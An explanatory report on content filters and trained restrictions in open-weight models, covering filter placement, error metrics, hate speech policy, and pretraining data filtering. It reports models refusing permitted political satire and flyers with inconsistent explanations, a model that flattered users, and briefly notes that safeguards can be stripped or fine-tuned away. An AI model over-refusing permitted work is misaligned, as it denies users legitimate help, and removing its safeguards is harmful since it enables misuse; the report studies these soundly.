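# Content filters and output restrictions in open foundation models, and how they work with application filters

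## Where content restrictions sit in an open model and its applications

A content restriction is a limit on what a generative AI system will produce. The usual targets are hate speech, sexual material, violence, and personal or financial data about real people. A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce these limits there because every request passes through its machines. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks, and it is open when its developer lets anyone download it. After the download, requests run on somebody else's computer, so the developer cannot see them and loses this point of control. Where a restriction sits then determines who can keep it working and who can switch it off.

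### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, often many billions of them. To write a reply, a computer runs the user's text through those numbers and produces the reply one word fragment at a time. The model has no separate set of rules for refusals, so the same numbers produce its refusals, translations and cooking advice.

Developers differ widely in how much access they give outsiders to their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a scale that starts with models nobody outside the company can use. The next models on the scale are available through an application, such as the image generator Midjourney, or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.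 Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, come after these, and anyone can download their weights, the numbers learned in training. Many people call these models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because most of their developers don't release the training data or training code.

Anyone with an open model's weights can run it without sending sensitive data to another company, study its internals, retrain it for a minority language or medical notes, and upload the altered version for others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models only several months behind the best closed ones.

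Developers also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once they have published it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the model library Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A library can delete its own copy, which stops many casual users, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

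### Who handles the model

Several organisations may be involved between the training of a model and its use in a chatbot. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) describes these organisations, as well as chip makers, data suppliers and social media platforms. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, published the report in July 2024, and it grew out of a workshop held that April with the code-sharing site GitHub. Four of the actors in the report matter most for content restrictions. The last column of the table uses the report's example of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

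| Actor | What it does | Examples in 2024 | What it can do about NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Trains a model and publishes its weights | Meta (Llama 3), Google (Gemma 2), Stability AI (Stable Diffusion) | Screen the training data; put in content filters |
| Host | Stores models for download, runs them for customers, or both | GitHub, Civitai, Hugging Face | Enforce its rules against models tailored to make such images |
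| Adapter | Alters a published model, usually by further training | LMSYS (Vicuna, made from Llama) | Put in content filters |
| Application developer | Builds a product on a model and decides what surrounds it | Midjourney, Meta AI's web interface | Detect such images; give users a way to report them |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. For *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), NVIDIA fine-tuned Gemma 3, a small open-weight model from Google, to label unsafe prompts and replies. NVIDIA is therefore both an adapter of Google's model and the provider of a new one. A host that runs models for customers can monitor how they use them, much as an application developer can, but a host that only distributes model files cannot monitor use after the download.

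When many parties are involved, each can easily assume that another has dealt with a problem. Srikumar and colleagues warn that responsibility can fall "through the cracks". Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is responsible for a harm.

### One request, and three places to stop it

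Suppose a travel company builds a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight language model, and a user asks it for a racist joke. The company's software can first send the message to an input filter, a program that scores how likely a text is to break the company's policy. If the score is above a set threshold, the user gets a stock reply and the model never receives the request.

If the score is lower, the message reaches the model. The model may then refuse, because its provider trained it to turn down such requests. If it writes the joke instead, an output filter can score the reply and withhold it from the user. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a filter called Jev, sorts every prompt into the four possible outcomes: the input filter blocks it, the model refuses, the output filter blocks the reply, or the user gets an answer.

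Prompt filters and output filters catch different things. A request for "the joke my uncle always tells about the neighbours" looks innocent, but the reply may not be. An output filter can catch that reply, but the model has to write it first, and the check adds delay. The Jev study tries a compromise with two thresholds. Jev blocks a prompt that scores above the upper threshold and reviews the model's reply only if the prompt scored between the two.

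The restrictions in the chatbot example are of different kinds and come from different people. The model's own refusal is a trained restriction, which the provider built into the weights through its choice of training data or through training itself. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google removed certain personal information from the training data for its Gemma 4 models and used further measures during training to bring the models into line with its safety policies. Google also ran all its safety tests with filters switched off, so the results describe how the models behave on their own. A trained restriction goes wherever the weights go, including onto a laptop with no application around it. However, it is the same for everybody, whether they are building a children's tutor or a tool for researchers who study hate speech.

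A provider can also publish a separate filter for others to run alongside a model. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, is a set of open-weight classifiers in three sizes that check prompts and replies against defined safety policies. A supplied filter like this has no effect until someone installs it. The third place is the application, where the travel company decides which filters to run and what they should block. An application filter may be a supplied filter that the company installed unchanged, one it adjusted, or one it wrote itself. NVIDIA's model, for instance, accepts a policy in the developer's own words, so the travel company could tell it to block political argument as well as racist jokes.

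The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) draws its main distinction between safeguards inside the model, which are hard to separate from it, and external ones released alongside it, which anyone can trivially disable. The institute still considers external safeguards useful because they prevent accidental harm, hinder unsophisticated users, and give developers something to build into products. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same view. It is a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model provider Z.AI, which publishes open weights itself.

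Only whoever runs the model can "trivially disable" an external filter, though. The travel company's customers cannot, because the filters sit on a server they cannot reach. They can try to word a request so that it slips past, but for them the filters are as fixed as those of any closed chatbot. Someone who downloads the same weights and runs them at home faces only the trained restriction, and further training can weaken that too.

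Application developers are more likely to make the mistake of forgetting that the provider's filters existed. A company that uses a closed model through its provider's service also gets that provider's protections. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* (2025) warns that developers who use its open-weight models will in some contexts have to add safeguards to match those in OpenAI's hosted products. OpenAI calls the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems that use the models.

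### What the Partnership on AI recommends

The Partnership on AI report lists 15 strategies for reducing risk. The one most directly about content restrictions is for providers to build safety features into "the architectures and interfaces" of their models. The report names two kinds. Content filters detect and block harmful or inappropriate material such as hate speech, explicit content or violence. Output restrictions limit the types of output a model can produce, for example by preventing it from giving out personal information or financial data.

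Application developers should integrate the provider's filters into their product, follow the provider's output restrictions, and add filters and restrictions of their own that suit their use. Adapters, who work between the two, could try to preserve or strengthen the provider's filters and restrictions. This advice is sensible because a travel company, for example, cannot retrain a model from scratch, but it does know that its chatbot shouldn't discuss elections, which the provider could not foresee.

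Srikumar and colleagues sort the restrictions by the content they stop but don't say where each should sit, which makes the wording less helpful to someone who has to implement them. The word "interfaces" is also awkward, because people who download the weights don't have to use any interface of the provider's. A provider can follow the advice by training the restriction into the weights or by supplying a filter, but only the trained restriction reaches users who don't install a filter. The report's example of a supplied filter, Meta's Llama Guard, appears under a different strategy, on guidance and tools for developers.

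The report holds developers to the same responsibility whether they build on an open or a closed model. It argues that choosing an open model probably adds no marginal risk that the finished product will be toxic or biased, or that someone will misuse it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, so the claim does not mean that the product is free of these risks.

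The paper gives no measurements to support this, but there is a fair argument for it. The travel company can put the same filters around either sort of model, and its customers use the same text box with both. Closed models don't guarantee good behaviour either, because users can get around their safeguards with prompts and some providers let customers fine-tune them.

The claim assumes that developers who use open models will install filters and keep them running, whereas a closed model's service already includes some filtering. The report acknowledges that safety measures for a particular use can strain smaller organisations. The claim also covers only applications. A person who downloads an image generator to make NCII at home is not using anyone's application, and the report warns elsewhere that people can fine-tune open models to create fake imagery for harassment.

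The paper acknowledges that openness makes the second group of safety features hard to enforce, because people can modify a model after its release. It calls on providers to fund research into restrictions that are difficult to remove, including "self-destructing" models that break when someone tries to strip out the safeguards. It describes this research as fairly early-stage.

### Measuring a restriction

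A restriction can fail by letting through content the policy forbids or by blocking content it allows, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose the travel chatbot receives 100 requests, 20 of which the policy disallows, and only an input filter blocks requests. The filter scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a threshold of 0.5.

| | Blocked | Answered with disallowed output | Answered harmlessly | Total |
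|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed requests | 16 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Allowed requests | 8 | 0 | 72 | 80 |

The violation rate is the share of disallowed requests that still produce disallowed output. Here it is 3 out of 20, or 15%. A false refusal is a refusal or block of a request that the policy allows. There are 8 among the 80 allowed requests, or 10%.

Precision and recall measure the filter alone. Recall is the share of disallowed requests that it catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of its blocks that were correct, here 16 out of 24, or 67%. Recall and the violation rate do not quite add up to 100% because the filter missed one request for a racist joke that the model answered with a harmless joke, so the system as a whole did not fail. Anyone comparing published figures needs to know whether they describe a filter alone or the filter and model together.

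Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose that at 0.8 the filter blocks 12 of the disallowed requests and 2 of the allowed ones. Precision rises to 86% and the false refusal rate drops to 2.5%, but recall falls to 60%, and 8 disallowed requests reach the model instead of 4.

Precision also depends on the share of requests that are disallowed. In the table that share is one in five, far more than a travel company should expect. If only 20 of 1,000 requests were disallowed, the filter at its first threshold would still catch 80% of them (16) and block 10% of the allowed requests (98). Its precision would drop to 14%, even though its error rates had not changed. Precision measured on a test set full of harmful prompts is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary customers a filter will wrongly block.

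The Jev study shows why it helps to count the four outcomes separately. In one configuration, Jev blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 181 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test set that also contains safe prompts worded to look dangerous. It also blocked 24 of those safe prompts, and the model refused another 3. A developer who saw only the total of 27 might have blamed the model, although the filter caused most of the false refusals. The refusal counts themselves can also be wrong. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* used keywords to recognise refusals, and reports that one of the three recorded for the model without Jev was actually a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

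## Deciding what to restrict and at which layer

Counting false refusals requires a written policy. A rule such as "No hate speech" is too vague, because two careful people who apply it to the same hundred posts will disagree about many of them, and a filter trained on their labels will learn those inconsistencies. Someone must then decide whether each rule belongs in the model's weights or in the application.

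### From a category to a policy

Legislators, platforms and researchers disagree on what hate speech is, according to *HatePRISM* (2025). The United Nations definition, which many computer scientists follow, covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. That could include a comedian's joke about her own family. Platforms therefore write longer policies that list protected groups, kinds of attack and exceptions. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) treats these lists as tools for enforcing rules quickly across huge volumes of posts, rather than as theories of hate speech.

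Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is a complete example. It defines hateful conduct as direct attacks on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, based on characteristics such as race, religious affiliation, disability and sexual orientation. Tier 1, the more severe of two levels, includes slurs and comparisons to animals or disease. Tier 2 includes insults and calls for exclusion. The policy protects migrants and refugees only from Tier 1 attacks. It allows people to repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, use one about themselves, or satirise those who use it. It also has provisions for borderline cases such as single-sex sports and swearing at a whole gender after a break-up.

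The policy's public change log shows that many of these rules are a matter of choice. An earlier version barred comparisons of women to household objects. The current text omits that example and expressly permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta could make these changes by editing the policy and its enforcement systems, which would not have been enough for a provider that had trained the old rules into published weights.

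A policy for software needs the same parts in a stricter form. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) covers an open-weight model that labels text under whatever policy it is given. The guide recommends that a policy contain an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and four to six short examples close to the line. It also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", state which rule wins when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments) works best, far shorter than Meta's policy. Layout also matters. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), accuracy on hate speech was about five points higher with a version of the policy laid out for human annotators.

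In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a practical way to find ambiguity in a policy before it goes into use. They wrote a draft and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning. A labelling program then applied both versions to the same posts, and people reviewed only the posts where the labels differed. If rewording changes a label, the draft is probably unclear at that point. They revised the draft and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). A rule can pass this test for clarity and still be a bad rule. They also left out any criterion that depended on guessing an author's intentions, which is a problem for hate speech because Meta's exceptions apply only where the speaker's intention is clear.

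### A hate speech rule, worked through

Suppose a company runs a general writing assistant and needs a rule that stops hate speech but allows quotation, counter-speech (replies that challenge hate), history teaching and content moderation work. The rule could read as follows.

> Hate speech attacks people because of their race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste, disability, sex, gender identity or sexual orientation. Criticism of an idea, a government or an institution is not hate speech. Text is Level 2 (severe) if it calls for violence against a group defined by one of these traits, praises past violence against it, or compares its members to animals, vermin or disease. Text is Level 1 (serious) if it aims a slur at someone, claims that such a group is inferior, or calls for its exclusion from work, housing or public life. Both levels allow text that quotes or describes hate speech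 to report, answer, teach about or label it, as long as the text makes clear which words are somebody else's. People may also use a reclaimed slur about themselves. A request for new Level 2 material breaks the rule whatever reason the user gives. If the purpose of a Level 1 request is unclear, the assistant asks.

The borderline examples do much of the work:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
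| "Report what the senator said about migrants, with the quotes." | Allow | The text attributes the words to the senator |
| "Help me answer a man who called my Muslim neighbours vermin." | Allow | The reply repeats the insult to reject it |
| "Explain to a class of 15-year-olds how Nazi posters portrayed Jews." | Allow | The text describes propaganda and explains it |
| "Now write a new poster in that style for the class." | Refuse | The poster would work as propaganda outside the class too |
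| "Which of these 20 comments break our rule on slurs?" | Allow | The user wants labels for existing text |
| "Write 50 comments that break it, so we can test our filter." | Allow Level 1, refuse Level 2 | The assistant can't check that the user is a moderator |

The fifth request contains hate speech but does not ask for any, while the sixth asks for it and contains none. A sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide separates the two cases by giving each item one label for what the text depicts and another for what the user requests. An input filter that scores only what the text depicts would block the moderator with 20 comments and the person defending the neighbours, but allow the request for a new poster.

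Unclear cases also need a default. Meta may remove an unclear post, while OpenAI's sample spam policy lowers the severity by one level and seeks clarification. OpenAI's default suits a writing assistant better because the user is there to answer. However, users can lie, so the rule has a limit that no stated purpose overrides. That limit prevents a novelist from getting a convincing speech for a Nazi officer, and a publisher that builds on the same model may reasonably want a different limit.

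Writing an exception into a policy does not guarantee that it will be applied. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published five cases in which Meta had removed posts that its own policy allowed. *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes a Greek drag performer using a slur about themselves, an Ecuadorian greeting a friend as "my cholo", and a Hindi history video about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary whose name includes a word also used as a caste insult. Meta restored all five posts, only one of which was in English, after the Board asked about them. Five cases chosen from appeals can't show how common such mistakes are, but they show which allowed uses a test set should contain.

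A similar gap appears with models. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) started from a short official policy that sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal. A model then developed a longer "playbook" from examples, adding clauses on self-reference and on counter-speech that condemns bigotry. Even so, the playbook's subgroup false-positive rate for hate speech was 16.8%.

### What content alone can settle

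Hate speech is hard to judge because the same word can be hateful in one sentence and harmless in another. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give two examples from HateCheck, a public test set: "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights." Röttger and colleagues, who built HateCheck in 2021, found that four classifiers correctly labelled only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but nearly all of the harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers' training data included plenty of harmless swearing but very few reclaimed slurs.

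The same problem arises with violence. A description of a stabbing may come from a thriller, a court report or a threat to a former partner. Sometimes even the whole message is not enough to tell whether it is harmful, so a filter that reads one message at a time cannot decide correctly. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult to a 13-year-old but innocent from an older sister planning a surprise.

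A card number needs much less interpretation. Its last digit is calculated from the others by a fixed formula, so a short program can reject most random strings of digits without reading the surrounding text. Known illegal images also need little interpretation. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already reviewed. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that such methods are efficient for known violations but work poorly on new material or subtle alterations. Context still matters a little for card numbers, because payment companies publish dummy numbers for testing and a bank's customer may want to see her own card number.

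### A test for placing each rule

A rule is a stronger candidate for the model's weights if it holds in nearly every application, if the system can apply it without information about who the user is, and if a downstream developer can undo it should it turn out to be wrong.

The third question matters because a bad application filter is much easier to correct than a bad trained restriction. An application developer can fix the filter by editing a line of policy or moving a threshold. With a trained restriction, the developer has to notice the problem, then try to override the restriction with instructions or fine-tuning.

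In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested whether two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, would change their moderation decisions when given a more permissive policy. The models first sorted 500 posts into "remove" and "allow" with no policy, then sorted them again under a policy that removed only explicit dehumanisation. Llama changed its decision on 50.9% of the posts it had first marked for removal, and Mistral on 73.4%. Fine-tuning on 1,500 examples raised Llama's figure to 60.6% but lowered Mistral's to 64.0%.

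These figures probably overstate the resistance. The researchers counted every post that a model had first marked for removal, and some of those posts would break the permissive policy too, so keeping the "remove" label was sometimes correct. The experiment also measured how models judge other people's posts, and their refusals to write something may respond differently to a new policy. A developer who writes a new policy into the instructions should still check whether the model follows it. Removing refusals altogether is easy, as a later section explains, so a trained restriction can frustrate an honest developer who wants to change one rule but barely slow someone who wants to remove them all.

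| Case | Holds nearly everywhere? | Can the system judge it without knowing the user? | If it is wrong in the weights | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sexual health advice | No | Partly, since age may matter | Clinics must retrain or switch models | Application |
| Blocking violence in crime fiction | No | Often | Writers lose ordinary scenes | Application |
| Blocking hateful examples for training moderators | No | No | Moderation teams lose a tool | Application, with staff accounts |
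| Blocking NCII | Yes | Mostly | Few legitimate products suffer | Model, with application checks |
| Blocking card numbers | Reciting real ones from training data: yes. Showing any: no | Yes for the format | A payment product may fail | Model for the first, application for the second |

A restriction on a broad category can block legitimate material, such as sexual health advice. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a 2026 case, "Vulva Anatomy Educational Video", in which the Board overturned Meta's original decision. A model that refuses all explicit language would make the same mistake in a clinic's application. The developer of a children's tutoring application may want to refer such questions to a parent or teacher, and can add that rule because they know the users are children.

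A system can often recognize crime fiction from its characters and plot, but restrictions on it still belong in the application because a thriller publisher and a primary school want different limits on violence. A request for abusive messages to use as moderator training data reads the same whether it comes from a safety team or from someone planning to flood a forum, and only an application with verified staff accounts can tell them apart. The drawback of leaving this restriction to applications is that a person who runs the model at home can generate abuse in bulk.

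Restrictions on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) protect the person depicted rather than the user, and an image does not show whether that person consented. A provider can avoid having to judge consent by prohibiting sexual images of any identifiable real person. This also prevents a few consenting adults from making such images, which seems a small loss. The rule belongs in the model because people can make these images at home, outside any application. The application should still check outputs because no trained restriction is perfect.

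Card numbers need restrictions at both the model and application layers. The provider should remove them from the data before training, because no product needs a model that can reproduce a stranger's card number. The application should check outputs for text formatted like a card number, because a developer can make an exception there for a customer's own card.

The hate speech rule also belongs partly in the model and partly in the application. Hardly any product needs a model to write new calls for violence against a religious group, so a provider can reasonably train the model to refuse. Whether to allow insults, slurs or a villain's dialogue depends so much on the product that the application developer should decide.

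### Refusals that spread to every product

A model can also have restrictions that nobody wrote down. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested ten commercial models from six companies, including open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Researchers asked each model for a protest flyer criticising a leader, government or institution, and for a satirical limerick about the same target. Five of the places they chose, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising authority. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers repeated each request five times and switched off the cloud services' content filters, so the refusals came from the models.

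On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast refused none, while Llama 4 Maverick's refusal rate rose from 0% to 30% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 16% to 59%. The requests came from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the user.

The models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping. In one reply, it wrote that it could not criticise "any other political leader" for a protest, but it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III.

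This finding rests on two English prompts and on model versions from March 2026. The study cannot show the cause. Companies may have restricted the models deliberately, or the pattern may come from the training data or general safety training. Taiwan does not fit the pattern, because it had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its free speech protections. The gap also disappeared when researchers asked for yes-or-no opinions on leaders, which models refused to give 41% of the time for both groups.

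Some caution about protest flyers is defensible, since carrying one in Riyadh is dangerous. A warning would address that danger and leave the decision to the user. It is less clear what harm refusing to write a limerick would prevent.

The Oversight Board's wider point is that a refusal in one model can pass into every application that runs on it, such as a bank's chatbot, a writing app and a search tool. The applications' developers may never notice the refusal, and may struggle to override it if they do. A rule against criticizing foreign leaders would plainly fail the first question of the placement test, but a provider can't apply the test to a rule it doesn't know it has. Providers can look for such rules with little effort by writing paired prompts that differ only in the country, religion or name, and comparing the refusal rates.

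### Dialects and minority speech

Classifiers can also introduce restrictions that nobody wrote into the policy. Sabadin and colleagues recount a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Part of the bias came from the labels. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so a policy's instructions to annotators should mention dialect.

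Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, found dialect bias in filters for image generators. They had a language model rewrite thousands of image prompts in five English dialects and checked that the meaning stayed the same. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, which many Mexican Americans speak. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service caught less of the toxic material in some dialects, by 3.1 percentage points in African American English and 4.6 points in Jamaican English.

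The filters were reacting to the dialects themselves, since random typing errors did not explain the pattern. Retraining the open-source filter on equal amounts of text from each variety removed the gap. The exact percentages may not apply to actual users, who may write differently from a language model imitating them.

Filters wrongly flag minority speech even in standard English. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. Words such as "gay" and "jews" made the services more likely to label harmless sentences as hate speech, and the services often blocked counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. They also missed a lot of implicit hate, which uses no obvious keywords. On one dataset with many such examples, Jigsaw's service wrongly flagged just 1.2% of harmless texts but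 missed 75.4% of hateful ones, while Google's wrongly flagged 39.1% and missed 35.5%. Anyone comparing the two on false alarms alone would have chosen Jigsaw's, even though it gave targets of abuse less protection.

More capable systems have not solved this. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, including two current guard models, which are models trained to label content. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a single native speaker at ranking hateful sentences above harmless lookalikes. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and Latin-script Hindi, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Developers therefore need to measure both false alarms and missed abuse for each language and dialect their users write in.

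An application developer can replace a biased filter, but if a provider uses a biased classifier to clean training data, the resulting bias is much harder to remove. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that training-data filters disproportionately remove African American Language, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Reward models, which rate a model's replies during training, also tend to give this dialect lower scores.

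### Who decides

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that strips refusals from open-weight models, objects in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. Weidmann was talking about the big companies with closed models, but his first complaint also applies to restrictions trained into open models. The Oversight Board's results give that complaint some support, since users met political restrictions that no company had announced.

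The usual reply is that unrestricted models hurt people. The same article reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a terrorism researcher describes altered models encouraging a user to build a bomb. This is a good reason for some restrictions, but it doesn't justify refusing to mock a king. The argument for restrictions is strongest where the harm falls on someone who had no say, as with NCII.

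A better reply is for providers to train in only the few rules that pass the placement test and let application developers settle the rest for their own users. Guard models that take a written policy as input, such as NVIDIA's, make this more practical. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that an ordinary classifier is not given the policy and must infer it from labelled examples. Changing a rule therefore means retraining the classifier.

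The provider still controls the rules in the weights. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, discusses the Oversight Board's study alongside a proposed US Federal Trade Commission policy statement on models trained to give ideologically distorted answers. But state control would be an odd remedy for models that seem to reflect state censorship. The Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* instead calls for companies to examine their own models more carefully and for independent experts to assess them continuously. The Board's full study also asks companies to disclose government requests that affect outputs and to tell users when a refusal results from a legal restriction or company policy. For open-weight models, its most useful recommendation may be that providers document their approach to safety in a standard form for the developers who build on their models.

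## Training content restrictions into a language model

A provider can build restrictions into a model's weights during pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and rarely refuses. In post-training, the provider fine-tunes the base model to answer requests and to decline those that the provider's policy disallows.

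### Filtering the pretraining text

The obvious way to stop a model from writing hate speech or pornography is to remove both from its training text. Nobody can read billions of web pages, so providers use software to filter them. The simplest filters drop any page that contains a word from a list, while others use a small classifier to score each page. The practice remains common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual material, duplicates and some personal data out of the pretraining text for Beam, a recent language model.

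For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and give a short reason for each score. They trained a small classifier on these ratings and gave the scoring instructions to Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight language model. Each page received the higher of the two models' scores, because the researchers would rather lose harmless pages than keep harmful ones. Some other models they tried were far too strict. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

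The researchers then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of the text. They also tried rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them. A language model rewrote mildly harmful pages (scores 1 to 3) to explain the subject with care. For example, it turned a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The researchers turned the worst pages (scores 4 and 5) into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics.

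All the models had violation rates close to zero after the same safety fine-tuning. They differed only after the researchers fine-tuned them again on school maths problems, which are unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining text | Violation rate after the maths training |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
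| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |

The strictest filter produced the worst result. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. They may be right, but a gap of five percentage points between two small models is weak evidence. The evidence for adding rewritten pages and refusals is stronger, because together they roughly halved the violation rate. None of the changes affected general ability much, and average scores on nine standard tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%.

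The effect on false refusals is less clear. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in their introduction, but their results section reports no increase on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. The second round of fine-tuning exposed the weakness of filtering, and many providers would not think to run that test before release. A later section covers how long restrictions of every kind survive such changes.

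Safety material may also help more when it enters at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Post-training may make filtering redundant. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered text largely disappeared after post-training, although the researchers had filtered out discussion of AI rather than abuse.

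### What filters remove by mistake

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One filter was a list of sexual words used to clean C4, a popular training set. Of the sentences flagged by at least one filter, this list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The flagged sentences include a reviewer's remark about a drag queen character who resembled the activist Sylvia Rivera.

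Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary web pages could be quite different. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge, a guard model, classified under toxicity and harmful representation.

Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so their study doesn't show how the losses would change a model's answers. But a model can learn about a group only from the pages that remain, and filters also remove African American Language disproportionately, as the previous section described. Word lists seem a particularly poor way to filter anything except the crudest pornography.

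### Leaving some toxic text in

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a provider may want to keep some toxic text in its training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They increased the share of 4chan posts in steps of 5%, up to 25% of the total.

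Their reasoning starts from how a model represents concepts. As it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space those numbers describe. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its greatest overlap with any other concept *j*:

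Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. A value of 0 means the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means it completely shares its direction with another concept. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training text, pushing a model away from it will probably disturb harmless concepts too.

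The table gives toxicity scores on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction while it generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
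| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Adding 4chan posts to the training data made the base model more toxic, but every treatment for toxicity then worked better. For steering, the benefit peaked when the posts made up about 10% of the data and shrank beyond that.

Li and colleagues go too far in calling this a "definitive answer" to whether providers should filter toxic text, because they tested only one small model and one forum. Their scores also come from Perspective API, the service from Google's Jigsaw unit that missed a lot of implicit hate in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues. Some of the improvement may therefore be a shift from obvious to subtler abuse.

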